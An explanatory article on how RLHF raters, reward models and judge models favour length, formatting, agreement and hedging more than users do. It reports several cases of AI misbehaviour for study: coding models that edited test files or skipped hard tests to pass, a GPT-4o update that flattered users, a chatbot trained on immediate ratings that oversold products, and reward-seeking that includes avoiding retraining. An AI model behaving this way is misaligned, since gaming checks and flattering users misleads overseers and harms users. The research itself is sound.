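# Rater and reward-model biases that users do not share, and what they show about whom a language model is pleasing

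## Who are the user, the rater and the grader, and what is in dispute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text, on judgements of its answers. Developers use it, or a similar method, on chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude after the underlying model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Typically, a paid rater compares answers to a question somebody else asked, a second model learns to predict the rater's choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

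Preferences that enter anywhere along this chain can end up in the assistant. Graders often favour length, heavy formatting, confident wording and agreement more than users do, and these traits tend to become more common with training. Researchers can measure this gap between graders and users, but it is harder to settle what it means. A model that pads its answers might be trying to please the user but misjudging what the user wants. It might instead be trying to satisfy whatever scores it, or it might have picked up a way of writing that serves no aim.

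### Feedback training, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is the starting point for the later stages.

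Next, a rater compares the model's answers. In the simplest version, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and the rater picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having a rater rank four to nine answers, since ranking four gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is a language model with its last layer altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answer the rater picked tends to score higher than the one they rejected. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Equal scores predict that a rater would be equally likely to pick either answer, and a one-point gap predicts that the higher-scoring answer would win about 73% of the time. The data don't include the rater's reasons, so if longer answers won more often, the model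 can use length to predict which answer wins, whether or not any rater cared about length itself.

In the last stage, the model being trained, now called the policy, receives new prompts without human labels. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's choice of words moves further from the starting model's. Without this penalty, the policy can start to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

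Developers repeat the cycle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data, reward models and safety policies keep changing. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still presents the basic stages as the standard framework, and cautions that human preferences are noisy and may differ between people.

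Two InstructGPT raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which gives a sense of that noise. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The small drop suggests that a reward model learns raters' shared tastes more than their individual quirks, but it doesn't show whether users share those tastes too.

### Other things that can do the grading

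Graders include reward models fitted to paid raters' choices and other language models, which can act as judges. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own responses during training, so human feedback is no longer the only guide (Fortune, 2026). Judges of this kind are cheap to run in bulk, but the policy may inherit their biases (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

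Users can also supply the signal directly. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

For programming and mathematics, the grader is often an automatic test, such as one that runs the code and checks whether it passes. Formatting such as bullet points doesn't affect the result, but a test can still pass work that doesn't solve the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with unit tests as the grader. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving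 the task.

### One question, several parties

Suppose somebody asks an assistant for the capital of Australia. One correct answer is "Canberra." Another, also correct, has a heading and five bullet points on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, Canberra's founding, its population, the parliament, and the common mistake of guessing Sydney.

The user was filling in a form and needed one word. The rater knows nothing about the form. The rater sees the two answers side by side, as one item in a day's paid work, and the longer one looks more thorough and contains no errors. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of a course on RLHF, reports that people on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers, tend on average to prefer longer and more complete ones, because these come across as more helpful and trustworthy. (A visitor who types a question there and then votes is user and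 rater at once. The words name roles, and one person can hold both.)

The reward model, which has no stake in the outcome, scores the bulleted answer higher if similar answers usually won in its training data. It will do the same for the next short question, even if every rater would have chosen the single word.

The developer, the company that trains the model, may want something else again, such as short answers because they cost less to generate, or full ones because they show off the product. Developers also shape what raters reward. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and told raters to value epistemic humility, meaning candour about what one does not know. InstructGPT then hedged too much. Asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved and listed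 possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers suspect that raters followed the instruction by rewarding hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the excess hedging came mainly from the developer's guidance rather than the raters' own taste.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the distance between their raters and the user. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, could not see the setting in which an answer would appear, and might misread what the prompt's writer meant. The criteria for their "preference" also changed, as they were told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

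A business that builds a product on the model often stands between the developer and the user. It may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which its customers may not want. Developers now publish rules for such conflicts. In March 2026 OpenAI described a chain of command made up of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, outside businesses and programmers, and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar order of trust for Anthropic's models, though not a strict one.

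### Three senses of what a user wants

Whether a grader and a user disagree depends on what counts as the user's position. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values. For judging a single answer, it is enough to distinguish the user's approval in the moment, their stated wishes, and their interests on reflection.

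A thumbs-up or a vote records approval in the moment. This approval comes closest to Gabriel's revealed preferences and shares their weakness, since people choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or discounting the future too steeply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything they value.

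Stated wishes are what the user asks for, interpreted sensibly. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several to choose from, so giving only one would take the request too literally. A request for a one-word answer leaves less room for interpretation.

A user's interests on reflection are what the user would judge to serve them, given time and good information. Gabriel would distinguish this from what is good for the user, since a rational and fully informed person can still want something self-destructive. The two probably seldom differ on whether an answer was padded or overstated the facts. Askell and colleagues use a similar test for dependence on an assistant, which they find acceptable where a person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. They also say explicitly that by helpfulness they do not mean pleasing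 the user.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows that users can approve of a model that does not serve their interests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive acts. In trials before the launch, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later suggested, more tentatively, that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Replacing paid raters with real users therefore makes the grader measure what users approve of, which can still differ from what does them good.

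### Four explanations for the same answer

A model trained this way might give the bulleted answer about Canberra every time, even though most users do not want it. There are four possible explanations. In each, "belief" means information that a model carries and that affects what it writes, and implies nothing about consciousness.

The user-pleasing explanation is that the model chooses its answer based on what it believes this user wants, but that belief is wrong. The model could easily make this mistake, because much of what it learned in training about people's tastes came from raters.

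A *reward-seeking* model chooses its actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will approve. The definition applies whether the model pursues approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. High scores alone do not make a model reward-seeking. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no notion of a grader.

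*Habit.* Training made bullets more likely because bulleted answers scored well, and the model now uses them without considering what the user or the grader wants. The boat is another example of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped because it learned a narrow rule, without ever reasoning about reward.

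Whom a model is trying to please may vary by setting. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks. They suggest that one model might rely on rough rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. Reward-seeking is also hard to separate from habit, because a model can be more or less aware of being graded.

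As long as the grader favors bullets and the model treats users as favoring them too, every explanation predicts the same answer about Canberra. The predictions differ when something about the grader changes.

| Explanation | The model believes nobody is grading | The grader has a flaw that the model knows of | The model learns that the grader now prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-pleasing | Bullets stay while the model takes the user to want them | The model leaves the flaw alone if it expects the user to object | No change, unless the model takes the news as evidence about users |
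| Reward-seeking | Nothing holds the bullets in place | The model exploits the flaw | Answers become short |
| Habit | Bullets stay | The model repeats only those tricks that training reinforced | No change until further training |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. A reward-seeking model that believes it is unwatched has no reward to pursue, and the definition alone doesn't settle what it will do then. It might keep using bullets out of habit. The prediction for user-pleasing in the last column also has an exception, because a model that cares only about users could reasonably suppose that a grader's new taste reflects theirs. A mixture predicts different results in chat and in programming, so it is hard to refute with evidence from one setting.

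The explanations also need different fixes. If the model has misjudged its users, better information about them should help. If the bullets are a habit, further training on corrected preferences should weaken it. Correcting the grader will also make a reward-seeking model's answers shorter, at least while the model believes the grader is there. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only update the model's beliefs about what earns reward, without changing its underlying preferences. During grading, a model that has learned to satisfy a better grader can look just like one that serves the user.

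## How is a gap between graders and users measured?

Even before a language model is trained on feedback, raters may want something different from what users want, and the reward model may learn something different from what raters want. The gap between reward models and raters is easier to measure, because researchers can count how often the two prefer different answers from the same pair. Measuring the gap between raters and users requires judgements from the people who asked the questions, which few studies have collected.

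### Isolating one feature

Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete or better written, so a correlation between length and score across a large collection of answers does not by itself show a length bias. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which the negative texts happen to contain more typos. A reward model that penalised only typos would then appear to penalise negativity.

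Researchers can measure how much a feature of an answer affects its score by changing that feature and keeping everything else the same. For a reward model R and a prompt x, let y(1) be the answer with the feature and y(0) the answer without it, which together form a counterfactual pair. The effect is the average of R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) over many prompts. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers have a language model write them, for example by telling it to make an answer longer and change nothing else.

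In practice the language model changes other things too. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues took film reviews that began with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model, and added typos to them. One review, beginning "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

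Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, which also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the right answer, zero. The method works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature under study. When they applied it to several leading reward models, the effect of length shrank so much that they suspect reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of cruder measurements.

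### Reward models compared with hired raters

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting and also asked people to judge the pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair. In a jargon-heavy answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis".

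Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contained an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The graders were four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

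Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a grader picks the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the grader's pick differs from the human majority's.

Suppose a reward model picks the longer version in six of ten pairs and people pick it in three, so their skews are 60% and 30%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which they disagree. If people's three pairs are all among the reward model's six, they disagree on three pairs and miscalibration is 30%. If none of the pairs overlap, they disagree on nine and it is 90%. The two can also disagree when their skews are equal, for example if each picks the longer version in five pairs but not the same five.

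Across the five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people picked it 20.9% of the time, so the reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon and the gap arose because people disliked it. The conflict rate exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, which is no better than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred, on a scale from −1 to +1. It averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

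On structure, by contrast, people picked the more structured version about as often as reward models did (89.5% of the time), and miscalibration was only about 15%. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was only slightly lower than people's, but they often picked the agreeable version in different pairs from the ones where people did, and miscalibration was 40.6%. Language models acting as judges were much further from people on sycophancy, preferring the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

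The reward models' training data is part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it and found that raters had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. When only one contained jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance that a reward model could still learn as a shortcut. The researchers then trained the reward models further on invented comparisons in which an answer with the added feature always lost. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did almost as well as before on a general test of reward models. Miscalibration on sycophancy rose slightly, to 44.4%, because the training reduced a skew that was already smaller than people's.

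The human votes behind these figures were noisy. After removing ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, although raters could also vote for a tie, which makes the comparison a little harsh. Even an excellent grader would disagree with many of these majorities. The skews are more reliable, because random votes would pull the human figure towards 50%, and for length it was well below that.

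The rewriting also made answers longer but was not meant to add anything useful. People can dislike such padding and still prefer longer answers that contain more information, as longer answers on Chatbot Arena often do.

### Using correct answers as the standard

Another approach uses no human votes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers, where a change of wording should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Four were recent models that scored near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

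The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a padded version of the correct one (477). The test measured how often a reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. The older model did no better than chance with answers of normal length, but often scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

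The direction of a length bias therefore depends on the grader, and it can also depend on the measurement. Fein and colleagues list Skywork-Llama-8B among the models that overcorrected, yet its scores still rose with length across a broad set of ordinary answers (correlation 0.267). Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models that mildly favoured longer answers. All four had been trained on an earlier collection of Skywork preference data, though only two were Skywork models. A general finding about reward models may not hold for the next release.

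To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good grader should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong, and direct wrong answers. All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

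In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, the high-confidence label would score highest only on questions where the reward model could distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. The correlation between these two outcomes was 0.35 for the best reward model and practically zero for the DeBERTa one.

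Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy using only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
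| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal grader would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. The DeBERTa model agreed with the user's suggestion about equally often in both cases, as if it made no difference whether the suggestion was true. Skywork-Qwen-8B did much better, but in nearly a quarter of cases it still switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

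Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. To remove the bias towards padding, for example, the researchers averaged the lists for padded answers and for concise ones, treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents padding, and subtracted it. This method reduced the biases towards length, confident wording and the position of an answer in a list, and average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one point. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. These reward models appear to mix agreement with the user with signals of quality.

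Correctness is a clear standard for showing that a grader can be distracted from the truth, but it is little help in determining how long or how cautious an answer a particular user would have liked, especially where there is no single right answer.

### Asking people closer to the user

The main limit of the comparison with human votes is that the voters had not asked the questions and had no use for the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves. For the other pairs, they hired people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and paid each a dollar for three or four minutes' work. The votes therefore measure the gap between reward models and raters, but not how far raters are from users.

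Research on emotions gives some reason to expect a gap between graders and users. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with the labels outside readers gave those posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grading an answer is a different task, but a grader who didn't write the question also has to guess what its writer meant.

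Users' own judgements also vary, so no grader could match them perfectly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

Some datasets, such as PRISM, collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used satisfaction scores that 90 people in China gave to 6,474 replies in their own conversations about planning recipes, gifts, travel and learning. When language models judged the replies without information about the user, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' own. A judge given a summary of the user's past ratings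 and requirements reached a correlation of 0.36.

A much simpler method, which reused the same user's earlier scores from similar situations, reached 0.33. Much of what the uninformed judges lacked may therefore have been knowledge of how strict each person was, and they did not necessarily value the wrong things. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) likewise reports weak correlations between automatic quality scores for AI summaries in web search and users' reported satisfaction.

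Users' complaints can help measure the gap, and they are more specific than scores. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. A language model revised each answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. They kept the cases in which only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, and asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It picked the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had. Otherwise, it picked the other revision or called a tie.

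A language model also decided whether each complaint was fixed, and on the real conversations its decisions matched a human check poorly (0.24 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement). The match was 0.81 when the researchers ran the test on answers into which they had inserted known errors. In that test, the judge picked the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. So the failure is real, though the lowest figure, 34%, is the least certain. The failure suggests that a judge can miss what the user cared about when it cannot see the user's objection.

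Readers' votes are a weaker substitute for users' judgements because they also depend on who sees an answer. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers that language models wrote to attract more or less engagement. In the answers meant to attract more, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, votes were associated more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

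Another way to get closer to users is to put hired participants in their position. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots decline requests, gave each of 480 participants eight requests to make, with a harmless or harmful motive for each. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The participants then rated the 3,840 replies on qualities such as how helpful or frustrating they were.

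Participants liked full answers best. Among replies that withheld something, they preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. It lowered their opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The researchers also scored the same kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These graders often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked flat refusal highest when the prompt stated a harmful motive.

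The graders and the people receiving the answers clearly disagreed here, but it isn't obvious that the graders should change. Participants also preferred full answers when their assigned motive was harmful, and a developer has good reason not to reward that. The study defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't tell the user anything is missing, so some of its appeal may come from users not noticing that the chatbot had refused their request. Participants were also playing assigned roles, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they kept to them.

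### Asking again once the outcome is known

Even the user who asked the question may rate an answer too early to know whether it helped. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on a choice, such as which television to buy. A rating at the end of the conversation depends on how well the user expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by describing the product too favourably. To correct for this, they propose *hindsight feedback*, in which the evaluator rates the advice after seeing what followed from it.

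In one study, researchers trained two versions of a chatbot, using a language model in place of human shoppers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a television had the required 8K resolution. The outcome was based on facts about the product, not the chatbot's description, so a misleading description could not improve it. During training on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value of the shoppers' choices fell. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

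Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about products whose features only it could access, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers scored each buying decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

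| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. As with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the gap is between users' approval in the moment and their interests. The experiment made such a gap easy to produce, because participants could not check what the chatbot told them and the requirements were not their own.

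In ordinary use the change may be smaller. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated their own conversations with language models and were invited to rate them again later. They re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, after 44 hours on average. Only the change in their trust in the answers was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.045). Most of these changes were decreases. In interviews, participants attributed some of their changes of mind to running the model's code or trying its ideas, and others to later events that reminded them of the conversation.

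## Do users want the long, formatted answers that graders reward?

By 2023 several research groups had noticed that a language model's answers get longer after RLHF. Most treated this as a quirk of the training algorithm until *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement from training. Later work found similar biases towards lists, bold text and emojis. Like graders, people who rate answers to their own questions prefer longer and more structured ones on average.

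### How researchers found the bias

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains raters' choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model wrote, one of them deliberately worse.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word), and compared scores within each bin. If training had improved the answers in other ways, an answer of a given length would score higher afterwards. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but the average rise within bins was 0.02, so length could account for about 98% of the gain.

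| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
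| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few bins contained answers from both stages. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, which kept answers shorter, the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

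The last row comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the target L. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers over the starting model's about as often as they preferred answers from ordinary RLHF over the starting model's.

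These judges may favour length themselves, but longer answers did not always do better. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on the length formula produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time. Removing the penalty for departing from the starting model lengthened the RLCD answers from 98 to 163 tokens and cut their win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty stops a model from reaching the target by repeating itself.

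Raters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the reward models learned a strong preference for them. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each comparison during training. The models made little progress on most comparisons. Where they predicted confidently and correctly, raters had nearly always chosen the longer answer. In most of their confident errors, the models had scored the longer answer higher. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation between score and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. That reward model seems to have learned to predict raters' choices mostly from length.

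In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested graders' preferences for formatting. For each feature, they gave graders 200 pairs, each containing an answer with the feature and the same answer with it removed. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, links 87.25%, emojis 86.75% and lists 75.75%.

Reward models were less consistent. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists. FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time and emojis only 15%. A version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases chose lists more often than the original did (84% against 68.5%).

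Zhang and colleagues also showed how little data can produce this bias. They removed every example containing the format being tested from a set of preference data, then added comparisons in which the formatted answer always won. When the added comparisons on lists made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons on bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14% raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. When the researchers used these reward models to train a chat model that already used lists and bold text often, both became more common, even with the reward model trained without the added comparisons.

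People share some of the graders' preference for long, formatted answers. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a large set of GPT-4's judgements, the averages were 325 and 239. Human voters also favoured bold text and lists, though less than GPT-4 did, but unlike GPT-4 they did not favour emojis and links. Longer answers may have won partly because they were better.

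### Ratings from the people who asked

The PRISM dataset allows a more direct test, because its participants wrote the prompts themselves. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each conversation's opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

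The researchers compared only answers to the same prompt, so differences between people or questions could not distort the result. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer, its position on the screen, and eleven other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69, less than length did. These effects are modest, since the best and worst answers to a prompt typically differed by 52 points, but people judging answers to their own questions clearly also prefer length and structure.

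Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. The longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

Participants also described the answers they had chosen, and tended to see longer ones as more factual, more informative and covering more viewpoints. They may have mistaken length for quality, though a longer answer often does contain more information, and Chen and colleagues did not independently check the facts. *Style Over Substance*, published in 2025, reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

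Participants' written comments were consistent with their ratings. Chen and colleagues searched the comments automatically and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. Praise for detail (32%) was also more common than praise for brevity (12%). The search found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found, so the true shares are higher and the ratio between them is uncertain.

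But the answers in PRISM, collected in late 2023 under a length cap, had a median of 57 words, or about three sentences. A user who wanted more than that might still find today's typical answer too long. Chen and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, which treats an increase from 50 to 100 words the same as one from 500 to 1,000. PRISM's answers were too short to test whether users would value the second increase as much as the first.

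### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's answers are longer, and its voters are users too, though often users who came to test models. The site ranks models by giving each a strength, β, and predicting the winner of a vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. If voters prefer longer answers, a model that writes them will get a higher strength than it would if its answers were the same length as its rivals'. *Does style matter?* (2024) explains *style control*, which LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced to estimate this effect.

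With style control, the chance that model A beats model B becomes σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The vector z lists the style differences between the two answers, in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ holds the weight that voters give each difference. The length entry in z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a tiny one. LMSYS then puts this value on a common scale with the other features.

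Fitting the formula to the site's votes gave a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. For two models of equal strength, a one-unit difference in length on this scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same difference in lists raises the chance for the answer with more lists to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that formatted answers had been winning largely because they were long.

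The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, from sixth to eleventh in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

Style control estimates which model would win if the answers matched in style, but it doesn't establish that the preference for length is a mistake. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning on a hard problem may write more and also be right more often, in which case the adjustment underrates it. The effects of style also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of web-search models in August 2025, after noticing that style worked differently there than in ordinary chat. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and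 emotional tone to the method.

### Llama 4

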